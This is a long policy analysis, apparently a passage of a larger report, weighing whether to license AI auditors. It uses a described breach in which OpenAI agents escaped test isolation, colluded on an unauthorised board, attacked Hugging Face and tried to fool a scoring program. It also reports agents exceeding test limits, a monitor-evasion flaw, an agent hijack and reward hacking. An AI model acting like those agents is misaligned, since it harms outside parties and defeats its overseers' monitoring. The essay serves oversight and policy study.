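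OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of what agents did and how they reasoned, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search would have missed any agent whose transcript lacked those signs, however important the agent was. After the investigators pointed out such gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used an unauthorised message board. The investigators checked this larger set by drawing 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. A practical licensing examination could give candidates incomplete records and test whether they notice the gaps.

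About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes agents that carried on for days because they were mistaken about the scoring. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that already has the answer and is trying to fool the scoring program.

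The findings are less certain than they appear from those numbers. The three investigators could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it lied to them. Greenblatt called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

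METR took no payment, but the investigators used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's model. As TNW points out, OpenAI was the subject of the investigation, and it also supplied the tool and the funding. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators could state whether it had removed anything important without an agreed description, and they reported that it had not.

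In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions while they drafted and redacted the report. They stand by their conclusions. METR depends on developers for access, not for fees as the auditors in Gujarat depended on factories. Paying evaluators from a central pool would therefore not end their dependence on developers for access as long as developers decide whom to admit.

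### Which changes can be traced to an evaluator

After the breach, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release, and that it was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It began to require automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It also isolated test environments more strictly and set clearer rules about who may stop a run.

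OpenAI does not credit any of these decisions to METR. METR and Redwood's work may have had some influence, since OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that it would inform the company's own technical report. But OpenAI was investigating at the same time, with help from the security firm CrowdStrike, and METR's terms excluded both the remedies and OpenAI's handling of the incident. That handling turned out to be important. OpenAI's own report disclosed how staff had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

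A less famous exercise provides better evidence that evaluators change what developers do. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which would have let an agent hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the researchers it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards. They had not verified the patches, and they published only a broad summary of their 61-page report.

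In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the draft federal bill would put in charge of licensing, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws, which it first thought attackers could not use. CAISI then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the systems the agent could reach and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI says the exercise led to real improvements in security.

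In both cases outsiders found a specific flaw that the developer had missed, and the developer reports that it acted on the finding. That supports two of the steps by which licensing could reduce harm, namely that evaluators find flaws and that developers act on them. But nobody knows whether OpenAI's staff would have found the same flaws a month later, or whether anyone would have exploited them.

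A real fix can also miss the main danger. OpenAI did not run its monitors on the July tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. An evaluator who tested only how easily an agent could evade the monitor might never have learned where the company had left it off.

### When the test does the damage

OpenAI (2026) described two other incidents from July, both in tests that outsiders ran. The contractor Irregular gave models a hacking exercise and told them they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the environment, so they did have access. The exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site through a basic flaw, then found and used credentials to operate it. By 4 August, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

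ITPro reported that misconfigurations at Irregular also led to incidents involving Meta and Anthropic (linked from its article *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, ran the other test. It deliberately gave agents internet access to download tools, but did not tell them clearly what else they could do online. It later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which in one case reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. UK AISI detected the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

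These incidents give supporters of a licence their first documented harm from unlicensed practice. A sunrise reviewer would still ask, as Colorado's did about dialysis technicians, whether a licence addresses the cause. It may not address the cause of Irregular's mistake. Large AI companies had chosen the firm as a specialist, so it would probably have passed an entry examination, and a competent firm can still connect the wrong network.

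Rules about how to run a dangerous test would reach more of the problem:

| Who ran the test | What went wrong | Would a licence for private outside evaluators apply? | Could a test-safety rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents escaped isolation and entered Hugging Face | No | Yes |
| UK AISI | Agents had internet access without clear limits | Probably not, as it is a government body | Yes |
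| Irregular | A misconfiguration connected the test to the internet | Yes | Yes |

Such a rule could require testers to confirm that the test environment is isolated, check that invented targets do not share names with real ones, and monitor network traffic during the test. After the incidents, OpenAI promised to review its expectations for isolating, monitoring and stopping tests. A state could enforce the rule with fines alone, and a licence would be most useful if the same evaluator kept breaking it.

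### What evaluators cannot yet measure

An evaluation can be conducted safely and still produce an uninformative result. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, such as passing a task by exploiting the scoring program.

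One set of results can yield three incompatible answers. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It succeeds without cheating in 8, cheats in 4 and fails in 8.

| Treatment of the four cheating attempts | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 8 of 20 (40%) | Less than 8 hours |
| Leave them out | 8 of 16 (50%) | 8 hours |
| Count them as successes | 12 of 20 (60%) | More than 8 hours |

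Each choice is defensible. A customer who wants honest work may prefer the first, while someone worried about what the model could achieve by any means may prefer the last. The score also depends on how many cheats the evaluator detects. If the evaluator noticed only two of the four, even the strictest rule would give 10 out of 20. Two competent evaluators could therefore publish quite different numbers, and a licensing examiner would have no agreed answer to mark them against.

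An evaluator should sometimes say that it cannot reach a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A licensing scheme would have to protect evaluators who do this, because a developer that needed a completed audit to release a model would have reason to avoid an auditor known for declining.

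Evaluations can also miss harm because they cover the wrong model or the wrong period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but its assessment window closed on 16 March, and OpenAI dates the first message on its agents' unauthorised board to 12 May. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a check on models awaiting release would not have covered it.

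### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

Placing evaluators inside a company for months could reduce that problem. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. It commits each company to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. It is voluntary and carries no penalties. According to National Law Review, it sets no qualifications or independence standard for auditors and does not require them to publish their findings.

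Those terms were therefore left to negotiation, and Anthropic and OpenAI have settled them differently. Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had desks, company computers and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

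In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
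| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

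Critics argue that this is not what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

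Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers, so he may hold a grudge, but few people know more about what outsiders could see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

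The rules on publication are better than those complaints suggest. OpenAI may not ask Apollo for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something it cannot establish independently, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Readers would then at least know where the gap is, which they could not tell in the monitoring pilot.

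The more serious gap is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. Illinois's bill would require an annual audit of much the same thing, so the assessors will gain little experience from these agreements in the work that the new laws most clearly cover.

Greater access also has a drawback. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than documents, but that those who share an office and Friday drinks with staff find it harder to criticise them. Anthropic's arrangement gives METR more of this useful contact with staff, but also more temptation to go easy on them.

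### A track record without licences

This work supports the use of outside evaluators. The evaluators found flaws that one of the best-funded AI companies had missed, and they gave the public an account of the July breach that did not come from OpenAI alone. The work is much weaker evidence for licensing evaluators, because neither METR nor Redwood needed a licence to do it, and there were no licensed evaluators to compare them with.

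The record also covers only the most trusted evaluators, since developers admitted METR, Redwood and CAISI because of their reputations. A licence is supposed to keep out the worst evaluators, who seldom publish work that anyone could examine. Any estimate of how bad the typical unknown evaluator is, or how often developers hire one, is still a guess.

Most of the weaknesses in the published assessments came from the terms of access. Passing a licensing examination would not have given METR more time at OpenAI than the six days it had, or a say over which events it could study. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR accepts that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

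A licence could help indirectly if its rules of conduct barred evaluators from accepting poor terms. At present a developer can choose whichever evaluator asks for the least. If every licensed evaluator had to insist on disclosing redactions, for example, a developer could not avoid the demand by switching to another licensed evaluator. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter calling for similar terms, including full editorial control for evaluators and the same access as a company's own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio. But while audits remain voluntary, a developer that dislikes the rules can choose not to hire an evaluator at all. A law requiring developers to grant this access would be more direct and would also help unlicensed evaluators.

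## How much proof to demand of a scheme that has no track record

Governments could never introduce the first licence for AI evaluators, however good, if they always needed outcome evidence beforehand, but if they needed no evidence they would adopt licences that do nothing. Writers on AI policy have defended four positions between these extremes. Most of them had rules for AI developers in mind, so their reasons do not always apply to a licence for auditors.

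### Show that a restriction works before imposing it

In 2023 OpenAI and others proposed that only licensed companies should build the most powerful AI models. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan opposed the idea that June in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government should restrict who may do something only if it can enforce the restriction and has good reason to think that the restriction will reduce harm.
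2. It could not enforce a licence to build AI for long. Malicious developers would ignore the licence, and the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier of the same quality became 44 times cheaper.
3. A licence would leave a handful of companies in control, which could make AI more dangerous. If thousands of apps rely on one model, a single security flaw exposes them all.
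4. So a government should not require the licence.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not state the first step, but the argument depends on it. The next two steps conflict somewhat, because a licence that nobody obeys cannot concentrate an industry. Both could still be true if only honest companies obeyed it.

The point about enforcement is weak when applied to auditors. A developer can train a model in secret, but it usually buys an audit to show to a regulator, a customer or a court, any of which could check whether the auditor had a licence. The point about concentration applies better. Kapoor and Narayanan want a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profits to evaluate models, and an expensive licence would keep some of them out.

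Guha and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation*, examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible, and cautioned against a rush to regulate. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same research, points out that terms such as "dangerous capabilities" are hard to turn into rules that everyone applies the same way. An examiner testing whether candidates can find dangerous capabilities would face the same difficulty. The brief still supports outside audits under government oversight, because they would let officials check companies' claims without drastically enlarging government staff. Someone can therefore doubt that licensing is feasible and still favour audits.

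If governments demand proof first, each may wait for another to supply it. The present arrangement, in which almost anyone may offer AI audits, has no record of success either, and it seems unfair to ask for proof only from those who want to change it. Defenders of the demand can reply that licensing, unlike leaving the market alone, takes away people's right to work. A government can also gather much of the evidence from a voluntary certificate, which restricts nobody. This is a good reply if dealing with the harm from bad audits can wait until the results are in.

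### Act first when the harm may be irreversible

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the available evidence sometimes understates the danger of AI. Severe harm may come without smaller accidents as a warning. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Companies also disclose selectively. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report that other researchers could learn from. And industries have often called for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". If the available evidence does understate the danger, a lack of proof is a poor reason to delay regulation.

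This argument applies more to some types of rule than others. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak science can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

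They recommend 15 process rules, including mandatory risk assessments by independent outsiders, prompt incident reports and whistleblower protection. They answer the objection that these rules would burden developers by arguing that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding practices.

Licensing outside evaluators is not among the 15, and the argument for those 15 gives it little support. A compulsory assessment adds a source of information about a model, whereas licensing removes any source that fails to qualify. Nobody can yet be confident that the excluded evaluators would have produced nothing useful, and a researcher without formal qualifications may find a fault that everyone else has missed.

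In June, Amodei (2026) called for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic did not know what form the worst risks would take or how best to test for them. Laws written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important dangers, so Anthropic supported disclosure rules instead. He now considers the risks clear enough to act on, mainly because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage AI could do to cybersecurity.

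Dario Amodei would regulate the most capable models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The models would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists four subjects for the tests: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The rules would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

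Amodei's proposals on who should do the testing seem to have become firmer. Goel's *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma* describes the evaluators in the June proposal as government agencies or accredited independent bodies, and Anthropic's framework that month recommended only exploring a licence. Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and the Greek news site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would now run the tests.

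The comparison with aviation supports testing the product more than it supports licensing the tester. It also depends on test results predicting how the product will behave in use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, adds that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell similarly expect the most advanced AI models to be badly suited to a simple version of medicine regulation, in which a product needs a government licence based on experiments.

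A critic can accept all of Amodei's views on the danger and still reject a particular remedy. Amodei's reason for waiting in 2023 applies to auditor licences today, because AI audits still have no agreed standard.

Twitter's security assessments show that requiring qualified assessors can fail. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission required the company to obtain an assessment every two years from a "qualified, objective, independent third-party professional". According to Lawfare's *Enforcement of Cybersecurity Regulations*, the assessors found Twitter's security sufficient while the company was suffering a major breach.

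Supporters of early action can answer that evaluators will learn to test AI well only by doing a lot of testing. They can add that an agency can improve a poor test the following year but cannot undo a catastrophe. These arguments support compulsory testing more than licensing, which could slow the learning by reducing the number of people who test.

### Adopt policies that produce the missing evidence

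In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the choice between waiting and acting an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a government that acts too early may entrench an ineffective policy, while one that delays may leave people exposed to serious risks. They think California's 2025 act on safety frameworks eases the dilemma. Under the act, companies design their own methods for managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check their claims. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025) first set out this approach.

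Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues made a related argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). As Casper and colleagues quote them, they held that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should meet a high standard of evidence. They also called for evaluations, incident reports and a registry. All 17, including Narayanan, wrote about the subject again with three others in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025).

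A government that first adopts policies that are cheap, easy to reverse and informative will know more when it decides on those that are costly and hard to reverse. For AI auditors, this favours a register or a voluntary certificate over a licence. A register is easy to abolish, but people who have spent years qualifying for a licence have a strong reason to defend it.

Casper and colleagues call the 2024 article's four milestones for policymakers "unworkably vague", and report that five of its authors had ties to the AI industry that it did not disclose. The Carnegie report does disclose that one of its writers now works for Anthropic and one of its advisers for OpenAI. Undisclosed ties are a reason to read an argument carefully, but they do not refute it. Casper and colleagues are closer to the 2024 article on audits than their criticism suggests. Both call for evaluations and incident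 reports, and they differ mainly in that Casper and colleagues want the state to make them compulsory.

More seriously, disclosure may not produce the evidence a government needs. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that companies should avoid writing down dangers, because the documents can be used against them in court. Incident reports may also omit whether an auditor had examined the system.

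A state could correct part of this by requiring each report to name the system's last auditor and the audit date. It would also have to decide in advance when to act on what it learned, or "gathering evidence" could become another way to delay. Anthropic moved from recommending a prototype testing regime in 2024 to demanding binding rules in 2026. Amodei now fears that early government action is at least a year behind the technology.

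### Build the profession in steps

The British government wants to develop agreed standards and good training for AI assurance before introducing any formal credential. It reasons that a credential depends on both, and that neither exists yet.

The UK government's 2025 roadmap gives some grounds for this caution. Certificates in AI assurance already exist, but the government found their quality hard to judge, and no organisation accredited by UKAS issues one. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that up to 38 per cent of tools for governing AI may use measurements that could result in harm. Certifying people as competent to use such a tool could do more harm than good.

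The government preferred to start by certifying individuals because the alternatives had drawbacks. Certifying the processes that auditors use would make it harder for firms to update them as methods improved. Accrediting firms would require general criteria for businesses that sell very different services. The government thought auditing could be the first speciality to get a professional certificate because it is more mature than the rest of the market.

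In the roadmap, the government set up a consortium and gave it three tasks for its first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills the work requires, and a list of the information auditors need from clients for different kinds of audit. Work on a certificate or register would follow. The government also promised £11 million for new methods of assurance, with applications due to open in spring 2026.

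Progress since then has mostly been organisational. By June 2026 the trade association techUK was to lead the consortium's industry advisory group, according to its *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the work on a profession, and the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead the work on measurement. Separately, a second group of 12 organisations was applying to UKAS for accreditation to certify companies' AI management systems.

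*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives a clearer idea of what the consortium has to settle. It reports interviews with 15 people who had experience of AI audits, evaluations, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, a grasp of the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each, how to apply it in practice and who should issue the certificates. Some thought standards would make audits more consistent, while others had found that standards limited what an audit could discover.

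Groves and colleagues recommend modular certificates because an auditor in finance needs different knowledge from one who examines social media. They also conclude that certification is "not a silver bullet". They interviewed only 15 people, several of whom would be directly affected by a new credential, so the study is a better guide to what practitioners disagree about than to whether a certificate would improve their work.

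The British plan lists what the consortium should produce, but not what result would justify moving to the next step or abandoning the plan. Without such a test, the steps could lead to a licence simply because each one makes the next look natural. The government also wants the assurance industry to grow from about £1 billion to more than £18.8 billion by 2035, and a credential could help firms sell more audits without improving them. Part of the reform that worked in Gujarat was changing who chose and paid the auditor, and none of the plan's first-year tasks does this.

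In the plan's defence, its first steps are cheap and voluntary, and they are useful whatever the government decides later, because an examiner cannot test skills that nobody has identified. techUK also reports that investors and insurers have begun to ask for evidence of assurance, so demand may be stronger than it was for the American software engineering examination. A government could keep these advantages and add the missing test, for example by moving from a certificate to a licence only if certified auditors prove better at finding faults than uncertified ones.

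### Three measures with different costs of error

Much of the disagreement over how much proof to demand comes from treating different measures as one. A government can require developers to have audits, restrict who may perform them, or let a certificate reduce a developer's liability. If a required audit is useless, the main loss is usually money. A useless licensing rule also reduces the number of audits. If an unreliable certificate still protects developers in court, injured people lose claims and dangerous companies have less reason to be careful.

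Suppose that each measure would either work or fail, with the following effects in a year. All the figures are invented.

- **Requiring an audit:** 100 developers each pay $200,000, or $20 million in total. If audits work, each prevents $1 million of harm, so the net gain is $80 million. If they fail, the $20 million is wasted.
- **Restricting who may audit:** Audits are already compulsory and prevent $100 million of harm. A licence leaves enough auditors for only 75 audits, but higher fees keep total spending at $20 million. If the licence works, each audit prevents $1.6 million of harm, or $120 million in all, a gain of $20 million. If it fails, the 75 audits prevent only $75 million, a loss of $25 million.
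- **Reducing liability:** If the certificate reliably identifies safe developers, the legal protection persuades more of them to accept checks, which prevents another $30 million of harm. If it does not, certified developers take less care and harm rises by $100 million.

Let *p* be the probability that a measure works, *G* the gain if it does and *L* the loss if it doesn't. Adopting the measure is worthwhile on average if *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means *p* must be greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*).

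| Measure | Gain if it works | Loss if it fails | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring an audit | $80 million | $20 million | 20% |
| Restricting who may audit | $20 million | $25 million | 56% |
| Letting a certificate reduce liability | $30 million | $100 million | 77% |

A government that was 40 per cent confident in each of the three should therefore adopt only the audit requirement, which would have an expected gain of $20 million (0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 20). The licence would have an expected loss of $7 million and the reduced liability an expected loss of $48 million.

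Suppose AI in this example were ten times as dangerous, so that every harm was ten times larger, but audits cost the same. The confidence needed to require audits would fall from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. The confidence needed to require a licence would stay at 56 per cent, because the harm prevented by better audits and the harm caused by having fewer of them would both grow tenfold. The confidence needed to reduce liability wouldn't change either. Casper and colleagues' argument for acting early is therefore much stronger for compulsory audits than for licensing or reduced liability.

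Different assumptions could reverse the ranking. If unlicensed auditors were so bad that a licence raised the harm prevented by each audit to $2.5 million, the gain would be $87.5 million and the confidence needed would be only 22 per cent. Evidence about the worst auditors would therefore be valuable. A useless audit can also make customers and officials less careful, as well as wasting money. If this added $60 million of harm, a government would need to be 50 per cent confident before requiring audits.

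A government can also try a measure before deciding whether to adopt it. Suppose a licence would gain $200 million over ten years if it works and lose $250 million if it fails, and the government is 50 per cent confident that it will work. If the government adopts the licence at once and keeps it for ten years, it can expect to lose $25 million (0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250). If it first spends $5 million on a reliable one-year trial, then adopts the licence for the remaining nine years only if the trial succeeds, it can expect to gain $85 million (0.5 × 180 − 5). Immediate adoption is better only if the government is more than about 91 per cent confident that the licence will work.

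This is the main reason to prefer policies that produce evidence, but its strength depends on how hard the licence is to repeal. If the government could recognise a useless licence after a year and abolish it, immediate adoption would have an expected gain of $87.5 million, about the same as the trial. In practice, licence-holders would probably resist repeal, and a universal licence would leave no unlicensed auditors for comparison.

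These differences suggest a different standard of proof for each measure. Expert judgment and documented cases of outsiders finding serious faults should be enough to require audits of the most capable models. Outside evaluators at OpenAI have already provided some of those cases. A regulator should still repeat some of the tests to find out whether the audits are useless.

Before restricting who may audit, a government should have evidence that people who pass its test find more real faults than people who fail, and that enough people will pass to do the work. Kapoor and Narayanan's caution and Britain's gradual approach both fit this standard. A register without an examination excludes few people, so it needs less proof. Illinois, unlike California, put the audit requirement first. Its governor signed the act in July 2026, and The Korea Times reports that audits begin in 2028 and that auditors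 must have demonstrated competence.

A licensing scheme should have evidence of outcomes at the developers it certifies before it reduces their liability. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* criticises a proposal in which the state would license private verifiers and partly protect the developers they certify from lawsuits. Verifiers that failed to ensure safety could lose their licences. Scholl replies that credit-rating agencies also had government approval before the 2008 financial crisis. They could lose a client immediately over a strict rating, while any penalty for a lenient one was years away. A verifier of AI models could face the same choice between losing a client now and perhaps losing its licence much later.

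InfoCom reports that under Amodei's November proposal, companies would remain liable for the harm they cause even if they complied with all the new rules. A government that adopted this part could require audits without first proving that a certificate identifies safe developers.

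## How the effect of an AI auditor licence could be measured

If an AI auditor licence were introduced, it would take decades to see whether disasters became rarer, because disasters are rare and there are few large developers.

### Why counting disasters takes too long

Illinois's audit law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which an AI model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Suppose a government wants to show that each developer's chance of causing such a catastrophe is below 1 per cent a year. It counts its observations in developer-years, so ten developers operating for three years provide 30 developer-years.

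If the chance were exactly 1 per cent and the years were independent, a developer would get through one year safely with probability 0.99, and *N* developer-years would all be safe with probability 0.99ᴺ. A safe record supports a lower risk with 95 per cent confidence only if a risk of 1 per cent would produce that record less than 5 per cent of the time:

0.99ᴺ < 0.05, so *N* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

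The government therefore needs about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, which would take ten developers 30 years. One catastrophe would raise the requirement to about 470 developer-years. The ten developers may also provide less evidence than ten independent ones, because they use similar methods and could share the same flaw. Even a good record would not show that the licence caused it.

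Less severe incidents happen more often, so a study that counts them can detect an effect sooner. Suppose developers with unlicensed auditors have one serious incident a year on average, and licensing halves this. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of finding an effect when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the study's "power"). This requires the true difference to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the 5 per cent level and 0.84 for the power.

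If incidents occur independently, the variance of a count equals its average. With *n* developer-years in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two yearly rates is √((1 + 0.5) / *n*). Setting 0.5 equal to 2.8 × √(1.5 / *n*) gives *n* = 2.8² × 1.5 / 0.5², or about 47. A common refinement, which compares the square roots of the counts, gives 46.

A halving would be a very good result. Certification under the workplace safety standard OHSAS 18001 cut injuries by an estimated 20 per cent, and an effect of that size would be much harder to detect:

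| What the government wants to show | Developer-years needed | Time with ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe risk is below 1% a year | 300, with no catastrophe | 30 years |
| Serious incidents fell from 1 to 0.5 a year | 46 in each group | About 9 years |
| Serious incidents fell from 1 to 0.8 a year | About 350 in each group | About 70 years |

The last two rows assume five developers in each group. They are also optimistic, because one bad decision can cause several incidents at once, and clustered incidents provide less information than independent ones.

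The count also depends on what developers must report. Latham & Watkins lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" under the Illinois law, and three of them involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the official total may stay close to zero for years. A broader definition would give researchers more incidents to count, but better auditors would then find more of them, so the licence could appear to make AI more dangerous. A state should record near misses under a fixed definition and note whether the auditor, the developer or someone else discovered each one.

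### Planted faults

Examiners can learn much sooner whether an auditor is any good by testing her on a system with known faults. Suppose they alter a copy of the medicine chatbot so that it recommends dangerous doses in 14 situations, such as late in a long conversation or when the patient is a small child. They seal the list of situations and give Mara the same access and time she would have in a real audit.

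Mara finds all 14. If she caught only 80 per cent of such faults on average, she would have had a 4.4 per cent chance of finding them all (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). The result supports a detection rate above 80 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If she had missed one, it would support only a rate above about 70 per cent.

A longer test that allows a miss would be better than a pass mark of 14 out of 14. An auditor who catches 90 per cent of faults would have only a 23 per cent chance of finding all 14. With 22 faults, examiners could allow one miss and still have the same confidence that an auditor catches more than 80 per cent of faults.

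The examiners also have to count false alarms, because an auditor who reported every answer as dangerous would find every planted fault. They can do this by leaving much of the system sound and deducting marks when a candidate reports a fault that isn't there.

The confidence figures assume that the faults are independent, but someone who knows how to find one hidden dose may find the other 13 the same way. Candidates may also work harder in an examination than for a client. To check for this, a developer could agree to hide a few faults in the copy it gives its auditor for an ordinary audit, though it would have to keep that copy away from the public.

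Laboratories already take tests of this kind. In a typical proficiency test, an organiser sends portions of the same sample, such as blood containing a known amount of lead, to many laboratories and compares their results with the known value. The international standard for organisers, ISO/IEC 17043, requires them to check that the portions are alike and stable enough, and to take precautions against participants colluding.

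Some of this would be easier with AI, because every participant can receive an identical copy of a model, whereas two tubes of blood may differ slightly. But a model that a developer hosts online can change during the test, and the same question can produce different answers, so participants would need a fixed version and enough repeated trials. Establishing a known value to compare their results with would be harder. Examiners can check whether participants found the faults they planted, but nobody knows a model's true ability to carry out a cyberattack, so a test of how well evaluators measure that ability could show only whether they agree.

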